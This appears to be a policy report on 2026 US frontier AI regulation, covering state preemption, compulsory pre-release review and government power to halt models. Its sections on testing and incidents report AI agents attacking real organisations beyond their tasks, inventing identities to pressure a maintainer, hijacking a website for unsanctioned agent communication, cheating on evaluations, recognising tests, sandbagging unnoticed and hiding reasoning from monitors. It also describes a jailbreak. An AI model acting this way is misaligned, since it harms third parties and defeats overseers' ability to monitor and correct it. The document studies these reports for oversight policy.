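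The industry's case for a single rulebook has some merit. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a December panel that conflicting definitions and duties create uncertainty and cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

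The association also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that figure covers AI laws of every kind. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and those are nearly identical. Their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so replacing them would do very little for small businesses.

States argue that they should keep the power to act because Congress moves slowly. The June House draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier bill died after the White House opposed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the December panel. But he also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state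 lines, which are most of what the frontier laws cover.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive. States would keep some enforcement power, because an attorney general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue a developer for breaking the federal rules.

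Khan mainly worries that Congress would end state duties before their federal replacements were working, because it can cancel a state law in a day but a new federal system takes years to build. Suppose the FRONTIER Act passed on July 1, 2027 and ended the state duties that day. Illinois's compulsory audits, due to begin on January 1, 2028, would never start, and developers would have until July 1, 2028 to hire a federal compliance auditor. The assessors who judge safeguards would come later still, up to a year after the first suitable one was licensed. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

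Trahan's November revision would go further and make the federal rules a floor, so that they overrode only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It would be hard to decide which laws are weaker. Fiefia's bill gave developers 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but it also required child protection plans for large chatbots. If courts compared whole laws, they would have to weigh the slower reporting against the child protection plans. Comparing one duty at a time would be easier and would preserve the stronger parts of a mixed law.

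A floor suits a field in which nobody yet knows which rules work, because any state could still add to it. That means the industry wouldn't have a single set of rules, but Illinois's audit requirement shows that a state can improve on what earlier states did.

### Did Anthropic contradict itself?

Anthropic's October draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts Anthropic's June position that states "should retain full authority to legislate" unless Congress passed a strong federal law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* includes the same quotation in its account of the draft but doesn't allege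 a contradiction.

Yeni Şafak's version of the charge fails because the quoted sentence describes what should happen without a strong federal law, and the draft proposes a federal law. The June framework expressly allowed preemption in specific areas such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting. Outside those areas, it proposed preserving state authority and resolving any ambiguity in the states' favour. Cimino says the October draft follows the same rule on ambiguity and preserves state common law on liability.

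Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, makes a better objection in comments collected by thezvi. Anthropic's June condition for preemption was a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Bores argues that the draft is weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than state law, so by Anthropic's own standard it shouldn't preempt anything.

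He is right about the condition. The October draft leaves out both the strongest June options for blocking models and the possible licensing of evaluators. Anthropic can reply that the framework let lawmakers begin with a "lighter-touch model", but it didn't say that such a model would justify overriding the states.

The reported clause against state suspension orders makes the problem worse, but Cimino has promised to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. That would narrow the preemption, but Anthropic would also have to strengthen the federal rules to meet its June condition.

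## Whether pre-release review should be compulsory

A legal duty to submit models for review makes sense only if reviewers find dangers that developers would miss or play down, and find them early enough to prevent harm. Outside testers found such dangers in 2026. But agents broke into other organisations' systems while developers were still testing the agents, and a review tied to public release would have come too late to stop the break-ins.

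### What outside testers found

In the spring, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The model also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts.

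AISI gives the models the same tasks, so officials can compare rival companies, which is hard to do from the companies' own figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because the company's tests and grading methods keep changing. But a hacking score measures ability, so a developer can't decide from that score alone whether to hold a model back.

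Outside testers examined both the behaviour and the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on September 3. AISI received a pre-release version with its cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests, switched off. In August, OpenAI was still promising to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing the model, so the testers probably had little time. Any who began that month had about four weeks at most.

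AISI's simulations gave Astra the chance to attack targets outside its assigned task. The Next Web reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

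Both results can be right, because the two tests put the models in different situations. AISI's figure also comes from simulations with the filters off, so it doesn't predict how often Astra would do this for a customer. But AISI's test revealed a weakness that someone relying on OpenAI's comparison would have missed. Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, complains that the launch announcement omitted the outside findings, although OpenAI included them in the system card.

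Other outside testers reported mixed results. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research found Astra falsified data much less often than Sol, while AISI found that Astra still sometimes exceeded a task's explicit limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports using the model to find a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database. Irregular says it is disclosing all the flaws it found to those responsible, so its testing may help the public whatever OpenAI does with the model.

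Some outside findings changed the product. OpenAI says it fixed the jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) that internal and external testers found, then tested Astra again. The findings about unrequested attacks were published but did not stop the release. OpenAI added a system to monitor customers' use of the model for misaligned behaviour, but says its internal use of Astra shaped those safeguards.

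This difference may arise because a company can often repair a filter within days, whereas changing how a model pursues its goals may require more training. Findings about how a model pursues its goals are also easier to ignore, since nobody can say exactly what rate of bad behaviour is too high. OpenAI itself made the best-documented decision to hold back a model that autumn. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

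Officials can also test some models whose developers have made no commitments to them. In July, AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability. Anyone can test a model once its weights are public, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw it.

### What a test can miss

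Tests quickly become too easy for new models. OpenAI dropped two of its tests for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page try to redirect a model, because recent models nearly always pass them. On a newer test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. It scored 99.99% on a related test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in the next model.

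A model with a near-perfect test score can still be dangerous. Astra resists 99.79% of one kind of attack, so about 2,100 out of a million such attempts would succeed. Attackers would also try methods that the test doesn't include.

The way testers run a test can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability, so a low score may reflect the limit testers set. It also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer without solving the problem can score higher than its skill warrants, unless testers read the records of what it did.

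Another difficulty is that models may recognise a test and behave differently. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent in a closed test environment. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. A model that can work out this much could behave better because it knows who is watching, though the test didn't show that this agent did.

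Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but in only 1% of tests it recognises. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 3%. If its successor recognises 90% of them and otherwise behaves the same, they will measure 1.4%. The developer could then sincerely report that it had more than halved the problem, even though the rate in real tasks was still 5%.

OpenAI reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing when researchers instructed it to. Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. These findings come mostly from experiments in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card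 that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Even if a model doesn't deceive its testers, a short review can't rule out rare failures. If testers run a model 122 times and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 2.5% of the time. A model that failed at that rate would fail 25,000 times in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise tests.

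Loss of control and recursive self-improvement are even harder to test for, because neither has an accepted measurement. OpenAI has suggested that the first industry-wide threshold should depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). That criterion is more specific than whether a model is "under control", but OpenAI's findings on Astra suggest that monitoring is getting harder.

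Reviewers might break the question of whether a model would subvert safeguards into separate claims. In a project that began in November, Apollo Research will assess four such claims about OpenAI's models, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke them to do it, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal an attempt. A reviewer with only the finished model could test the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. Testing the rest requires access to the company's development process, including training data and records of internal use.

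### Incidents before release

The Hugging Face breach in July began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Other cases came to light afterwards. A Reuters report in The Standard says that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication earlier in the year. In the spring, some of them hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without disclosing it.

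Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed a fourth case in September. That month, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

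A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered the tests and the training run behind these incidents. A reviewer of the finished product might have learned about the incidents later, but only if the company had kept good records and was willing to share them.

Outside testing has also caused an incident. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with seven models, giving them internet access and again turning off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

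Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These figures aren't reliable estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

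AISI was not testing for deception and had not told the agents not to deceive anybody. It discovered the problem on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. The findings affected AISI's testing practices more clearly than they affected either model. The institute has since begun to restrict internet access and monitor each test as it runs.

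### When a review should take place

If the worst behaviour can appear during training or testing, a law needs to apply to models before their release. Developers have already accepted this in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them and found that evaluations typically take place during training and both before and after deployment.

OpenAI went further on September 28, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and the model may learn to cheat to raise that score. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become full safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough.

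OpenAI's guidelines cover how the company discourages bad behaviour, contains the model and watches for trouble. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should search their training data for tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review the case and each could veto the training run.

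These reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for a nuclear plant or an aircraft. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. A law with the same scope might not cover the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an evaluation, so any law should explicitly include testing.

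The table compares the possible triggers for an outside review.

| Review takes place | What reviewers can examine | Would it have come before the Hugging Face breach? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before public release | Finished model and its safeguards | No | Misses training, testing and internal use |
| Before a large training run | Plans for containment and monitoring, and earlier versions of the model | Yes, if the rule also covered tests | No finished model to test |
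| Before internal deployment | A working model | Only if testing counted as deployment | Delays the company's own research |
| At fixed intervals | Everything the company is running at the time | Only if the date happened to fall right | Models can come and go between reviews |
| Continuously, by evaluators inside the company | Training, testing and internal use as they happen | Yes | Expensive, and evaluators may grow close to the company |

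A review triggered by training comes too early to find most dangerous abilities, but reviewers can still judge whether the containment would hold if the model proved dangerous. They should review the company's general system for approving research, because examining every experiment would be impractical. OpenAI now requires a separate approved safety justification for each research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

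The best time to test the model itself is probably at internal deployment, when it works and staff are about to give it access to valuable code and company systems. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, then restricted that use for an initial period before giving more staff access. Outside reviewers could test a model during such a period, when a few employees can already use it. This would reduce the disruption to research but not eliminate it.

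The law currently requires less than this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they will evade oversight. OpenAI says it also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to customers, so the framework covers only part of what the company says it does voluntarily.

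Reviews at fixed intervals work better for checking a company's habits than for catching problems with a particular model. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, then six months after a review, models could complete tasks 2.8 times as long as they could at the time of that review. Anthropic acknowledges in its June framework that six-monthly risk reports may become too infrequent if progress speeds up.

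Evaluators inside the company could fill these gaps. OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If Astra's testers began in August, they had less than a quarter of that time. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details but not conclusions that OpenAI dislikes.

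An experiment OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face breach suggests that continuous monitoring would have been more effective against it than any scheduled review. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity through its improved monitoring system, which raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the system after the breach, so detecting this attack was easier than detecting a new kind would be. Still, an outside reviewer could check before a test begins that such a system is running and that somebody will respond to the alarm.

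### What a legal duty would add

Compulsory review matters most for developers that would not volunteer their models. Suppose companies volunteer 25 of the 30 frontier models released in a year, and one in 20 of those has a serious flaw, compared with one in five of the models they withhold. Reviewers would examine 83% of all the models but, on average, only 1.25 of the 2.25 flawed ones, or 56%.

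If withheld models were no more dangerous than the others, voluntary review would miss only a sixth of the flaws. There is no good data on whether withheld models are more dangerous. But a developer that knows of a problem has more to lose from an outside test, so it would be unwise to assume that withheld models are as safe as the rest.

A law would also protect cautious companies from careless competitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained of making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If review were compulsory, a company that submitted to a thorough review would know that its rivals had to do the same. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI also thinks common standards could supply shared definitions of good evidence.

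Evaluators' limited access is another reason to make review a legal duty. Under the November agreements, OpenAI gives assessors only some of the resources its researchers use, which thezvi considers short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. A law could give evaluators a right to relevant records and let them report confidentially to a regulator what employees tell them.

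A duty to undergo testing would, on its own, change less for a company that already cooperates. OpenAI let AISI test Astra, published unfavourable results and released the model. It could do the same under its own proposal for compulsory review without a veto. For such a company, the benefit of compulsion would come from rules about timing, access and publication, which many voluntary arrangements leave to the developer.

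### What it would cost

The most obvious drawback of compulsory review is delay, which an earlier start can reduce. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. If it had handed the model over that day for a 30-day review, the review would have ended on September 6, three days after the actual release. If the review had started only when the company considered the product finished, it would have delayed the release by the full 30 days.

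The costs of making a model safer are easily mistaken for costs of review. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tighter security caused significant costs and delays to its research. The company's monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At that rate, a developer that spent $500 million a year on running them would pay another $100 million. OpenAI took on these costs voluntarily, and compulsory review would impose similar ones on less careful rivals, which is part of its purpose.

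A more serious objection is that review could become box-ticking. Once the law requires safety cases, companies can hire people to write persuasive ones, and officials who must read dozens may check little more than whether each section is there. OpenAI suggests counting the quality of safety cases and incident responses in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for training. That would give managers a reason to take safety cases seriously, but perhaps also to make them look good. Outside evaluators could counter this by picking a few claims from each case and testing them without notice.

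A law could also lock in outdated tests, such as the prompt injection tests that OpenAI has dropped. An agency could update its tests faster than Congress could, but Khan points out that an agency can't rewrite binding requirements at will. It would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. She thinks this process helps protect the rules from capture by industry, so Congress shouldn't simply exempt the agency from it.

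A better approach is to make the review compulsory but let the reviewers choose the tests. The law could specify which dangers they must consider, what access they get and when they start, and require them to publish how confident they are in their conclusions. It should not set a pass mark for loss of control while there is no accepted way to measure that risk. A common test makes more sense for hacking ability, where AISI already gives rival models the same tasks, provided officials replace the test when it becomes too easy for new models.

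Khan expects startups to face a "tollbooth" cost as they become frontier developers. That cost would be lower if the tests were publicly funded, or if a small company could reuse evidence from earlier reviews when it had made only minor changes.

Finally, with more compulsory testing, evaluators would more often run powerful models with their safeguards off. Even AISI, an experienced public body, took three days to notice that an agent was targeting strangers, and many private evaluators would have fewer security staff. Anthropic's framework would require anyone with such access to keep security proportionate to the danger, and OpenAI has promised to recommend controls to its testing partners. A law that compels developers to hand over their models should set binding security rules for testers and require them to report their own incidents.

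## Who should be able to halt a model, and on what evidence

If a reviewer reports a dangerous flaw and the developer disagrees, the model stays on sale unless someone has the power to overrule the developer. Most of the public argument about that power is over whether an official or a judge should hold it, but the rest of its design can matter just as much.

The proof required is probably the most important part of a power to halt a model. An official can show that a company skipped a compulsory test by pointing to the missing paperwork, but showing that a catastrophe is about to happen takes a forecast, which the company will counter with its own. Urgency makes this harder, since nobody can establish much about a model in a day. It therefore makes sense to accept thin evidence for a short halt and require better evidence for a longer one, as the FRONTIER Act roughly does with its provisional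 and final orders.

An order can stop training, internal use, a new release, or access to a model already on sale. Cutting off customers does not stop agents running inside the developer's own network, and stopping a training run does not affect the current product. An official must justify renewing an order that expires on a fixed date, while a company must offer concessions to get an open-ended order lifted. Courts also have to review orders quickly, because a ruling after three months is little help against a two-week halt.

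The US government has forced a frontier model off the market once, in June 2026. It used export-control law, which Congress wrote for other purposes, so officials settled most of these questions as they went along.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers to block dangerous requests. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

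Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

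The trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found a jailbreak for Fable and told Anthropic. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy then mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

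| Date (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by Anthropic's account |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposes export controls |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone |
| June 16 | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
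| June 26 | Commerce allows a select group of US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before it could make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own staff. Breaking the order could bring civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whose use the order did not restrict.

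The order was an odd response to the danger. If officials had feared that the model would escape its developer's control, the order would have been nearly useless, because American employees could have kept running and training the model. It did stop Anthropic's foreign researchers from doing so, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

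The order also affected businesses that had built Fable into their own software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies could lose service even if all their users were American. It advised them to check whether any of their tools switched automatically to the newest model, since a foreign contractor might then use a restricted model without knowing it. Anthropic's older models stayed available, which limited the disruption.

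### Two accounts of the evidence

In his letter, Lutnick justified the controls by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Officials gave a different reason in public. The White House adviser David Sacks cited the jailbreak, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused, Fortune (2026) reported.

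Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the concern. The company had seen the technique used to find a small number of minor, already known software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws when Anthropic later tested them. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

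Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She wrote that the technique came down to three words, "Fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people would ask when defending their own systems. Neither her review nor the retests are independent evidence, because Anthropic chose her and ran the retests itself. But Anthropic named the models it tested, which gives others something to check, while Sacks only described how serious the flaw was.

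Neither side disputes that Anthropic kept Fable on sale after officials asked it to stop. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if the company had paused access or moved to fix the flaw. That may well be true, and if so, the government may have been punishing the company's attitude as well as responding to a danger. This is an argument for requiring written evidence.

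The terms for lifting the order were just as unclear. Officials reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Customers around the world got Fable back, so the settlement addressed the jailbreak much more than the danger described in Lutnick's letter.

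### Whether the order was legal

The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Commerce had never sent one as broad as the Anthropic directive.

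Commerce relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from listed countries, yet it restricted every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd and adds that the letter didn't identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

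The government's best answer is that a rival could use distillation, asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the replies, to copy much of the model's ability without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules don't treat sharing the runnable version of ordinary software with a foreigner as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

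Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal authority plausible. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate them from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law didn't clearly cover it. Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

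Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. So an order with doubtful authority could achieve most of what officials wanted before a judge had much time to consider it.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a fast, sweeping halt as the conservative choice if officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, because officials could argue about the technical merits afterwards. This argument is persuasive for the first few days, but less so by the second week, when the government had had time to produce its evidence.

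On June 18 four members of the House, from both parties, asked Lutnick for that evidence. The twelve questions in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), covered who had tested the model, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to respond, what would end the restriction, and who would decide. Five weeks later, two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced separate bills with statutory shutdown powers.

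### What each side takes the episode to prove

The halt worked for the administration. It got a fix, and Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and contribute computing power. An official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although the administration's own executive order, signed four weeks earlier, authorised no compulsory licensing. A person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

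Anthropic still wants the government to be able to stop a model, but it draws the opposite lesson about how this should be done. It says government involvement in releases needs a "durable, transparent process", written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. The company has an interest in predictability. It had just filed for a share sale, and Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

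People who oppose licensing altogether also found support in this case. Danny Jenkins, the chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that controls would leave the United States behind while criminals ignored them. He had used a less powerful Claude model to write working ransomware that week. His demonstration supports Anthropic's claim that the abilities were not unique to Fable, but it also raises concern about the models that stayed on sale.

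The episode is most useful as evidence about speed. Officials went from Jassy's warning to a shutdown in little more than a day, faster than they normally could under any of the proposed laws. Restoring access took 18 days, partly because nobody had written down what evidence would be enough. Lutnick's June 26 letter also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

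Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. People could still disagree about how to weigh the scores for a jailbreak like the one Amazon found. If the retests are right, that jailbreak added almost nothing to existing tools, but anyone can type "Fix this code". Before the next emergency, officials would need to decide which of those facts matters more.

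### Companies that stopped themselves

Developers also halted their own work in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training, put a major training run on hold and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic put off training its next model.

The companies lost real money and time to these halts, which also covered training, as the June order did not. Self-restraint is worth having under any law, partly because a developer can act on what its engineers saw that morning without first convincing an official.

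Voluntary halts are hard to rely on. The companies chose when to stop, how much to stop and what would let them start again. Anthropic delayed one model and released two others in November. OpenAI made its decisions after its agents had already broken into other companies' systems. In June, when the warning came from outside, Anthropic judged the evidence weak and kept selling. It may have been right, but a company that trusts its own tests will tend to favor them most when outside tests threaten its newest product.

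Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed the company to keep its models' risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, which would have meant pausing if it couldn't. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to stay in line with them in some situations where it can be confident that its main rivals are doing the same.

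Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on every developer. If only the careful ones stop, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a good argument against a long pause in general development. It is weaker when the danger comes from a particular product. If one company's model helps people make a pathogen and no other model does, withdrawing it removes that danger even if every rival carries on. The argument applies again only once somebody else sells a model that can do the same.

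The policy also makes a fairly strong case for outside authority. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Its October draft bill would give a judge a much smaller role, allowing intervention only after Commerce had proved an imminent danger.

### One finding under four schemes

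Suppose each proposed law is in force and working as written, and a very large developer is selling a model to the public. On day 0 an outside evaluator finishes an assessment and finds that a short prompt gets past the model's filters and produces useful help with making a pathogen. The evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will use this help within a year and kill 10,000 people, but has seen no sign that anyone is trying. The developer disputes the finding and keeps selling the model.

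| Scheme | Who learns of the finding | Who can stop the model | Earliest day it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with no stated deadline | The developer | Whenever the developer decides |
| Anthropic's October draft | Commerce within 72 hours, if the evaluator considers the risk imminent | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | No fixed day |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce and the developer at the same time | The Secretary of Commerce | Day 0, if everyone acts at once |
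| Voluntary review | The developer and its board committee | The developer | Whenever the developer decides |

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could pass the finding on but could not order any action. The blueprint doesn't require the developer to respond publicly to this kind of assessment, though it does require a public response to a pre-release evaluation.

Under Anthropic's draft, the duty to report within 72 hours depends on the evaluator's own judgment, so an evaluator who thought a 1% chance over a year was not imminent would not have to report it. If the evaluator did report on day 3, Commerce took a week to build its own case and the judge took another week to order a halt, the model would stop on day 17, though the judge could also refuse. Both one-week periods are assumptions, because published accounts of the draft mention no deadline for either step.

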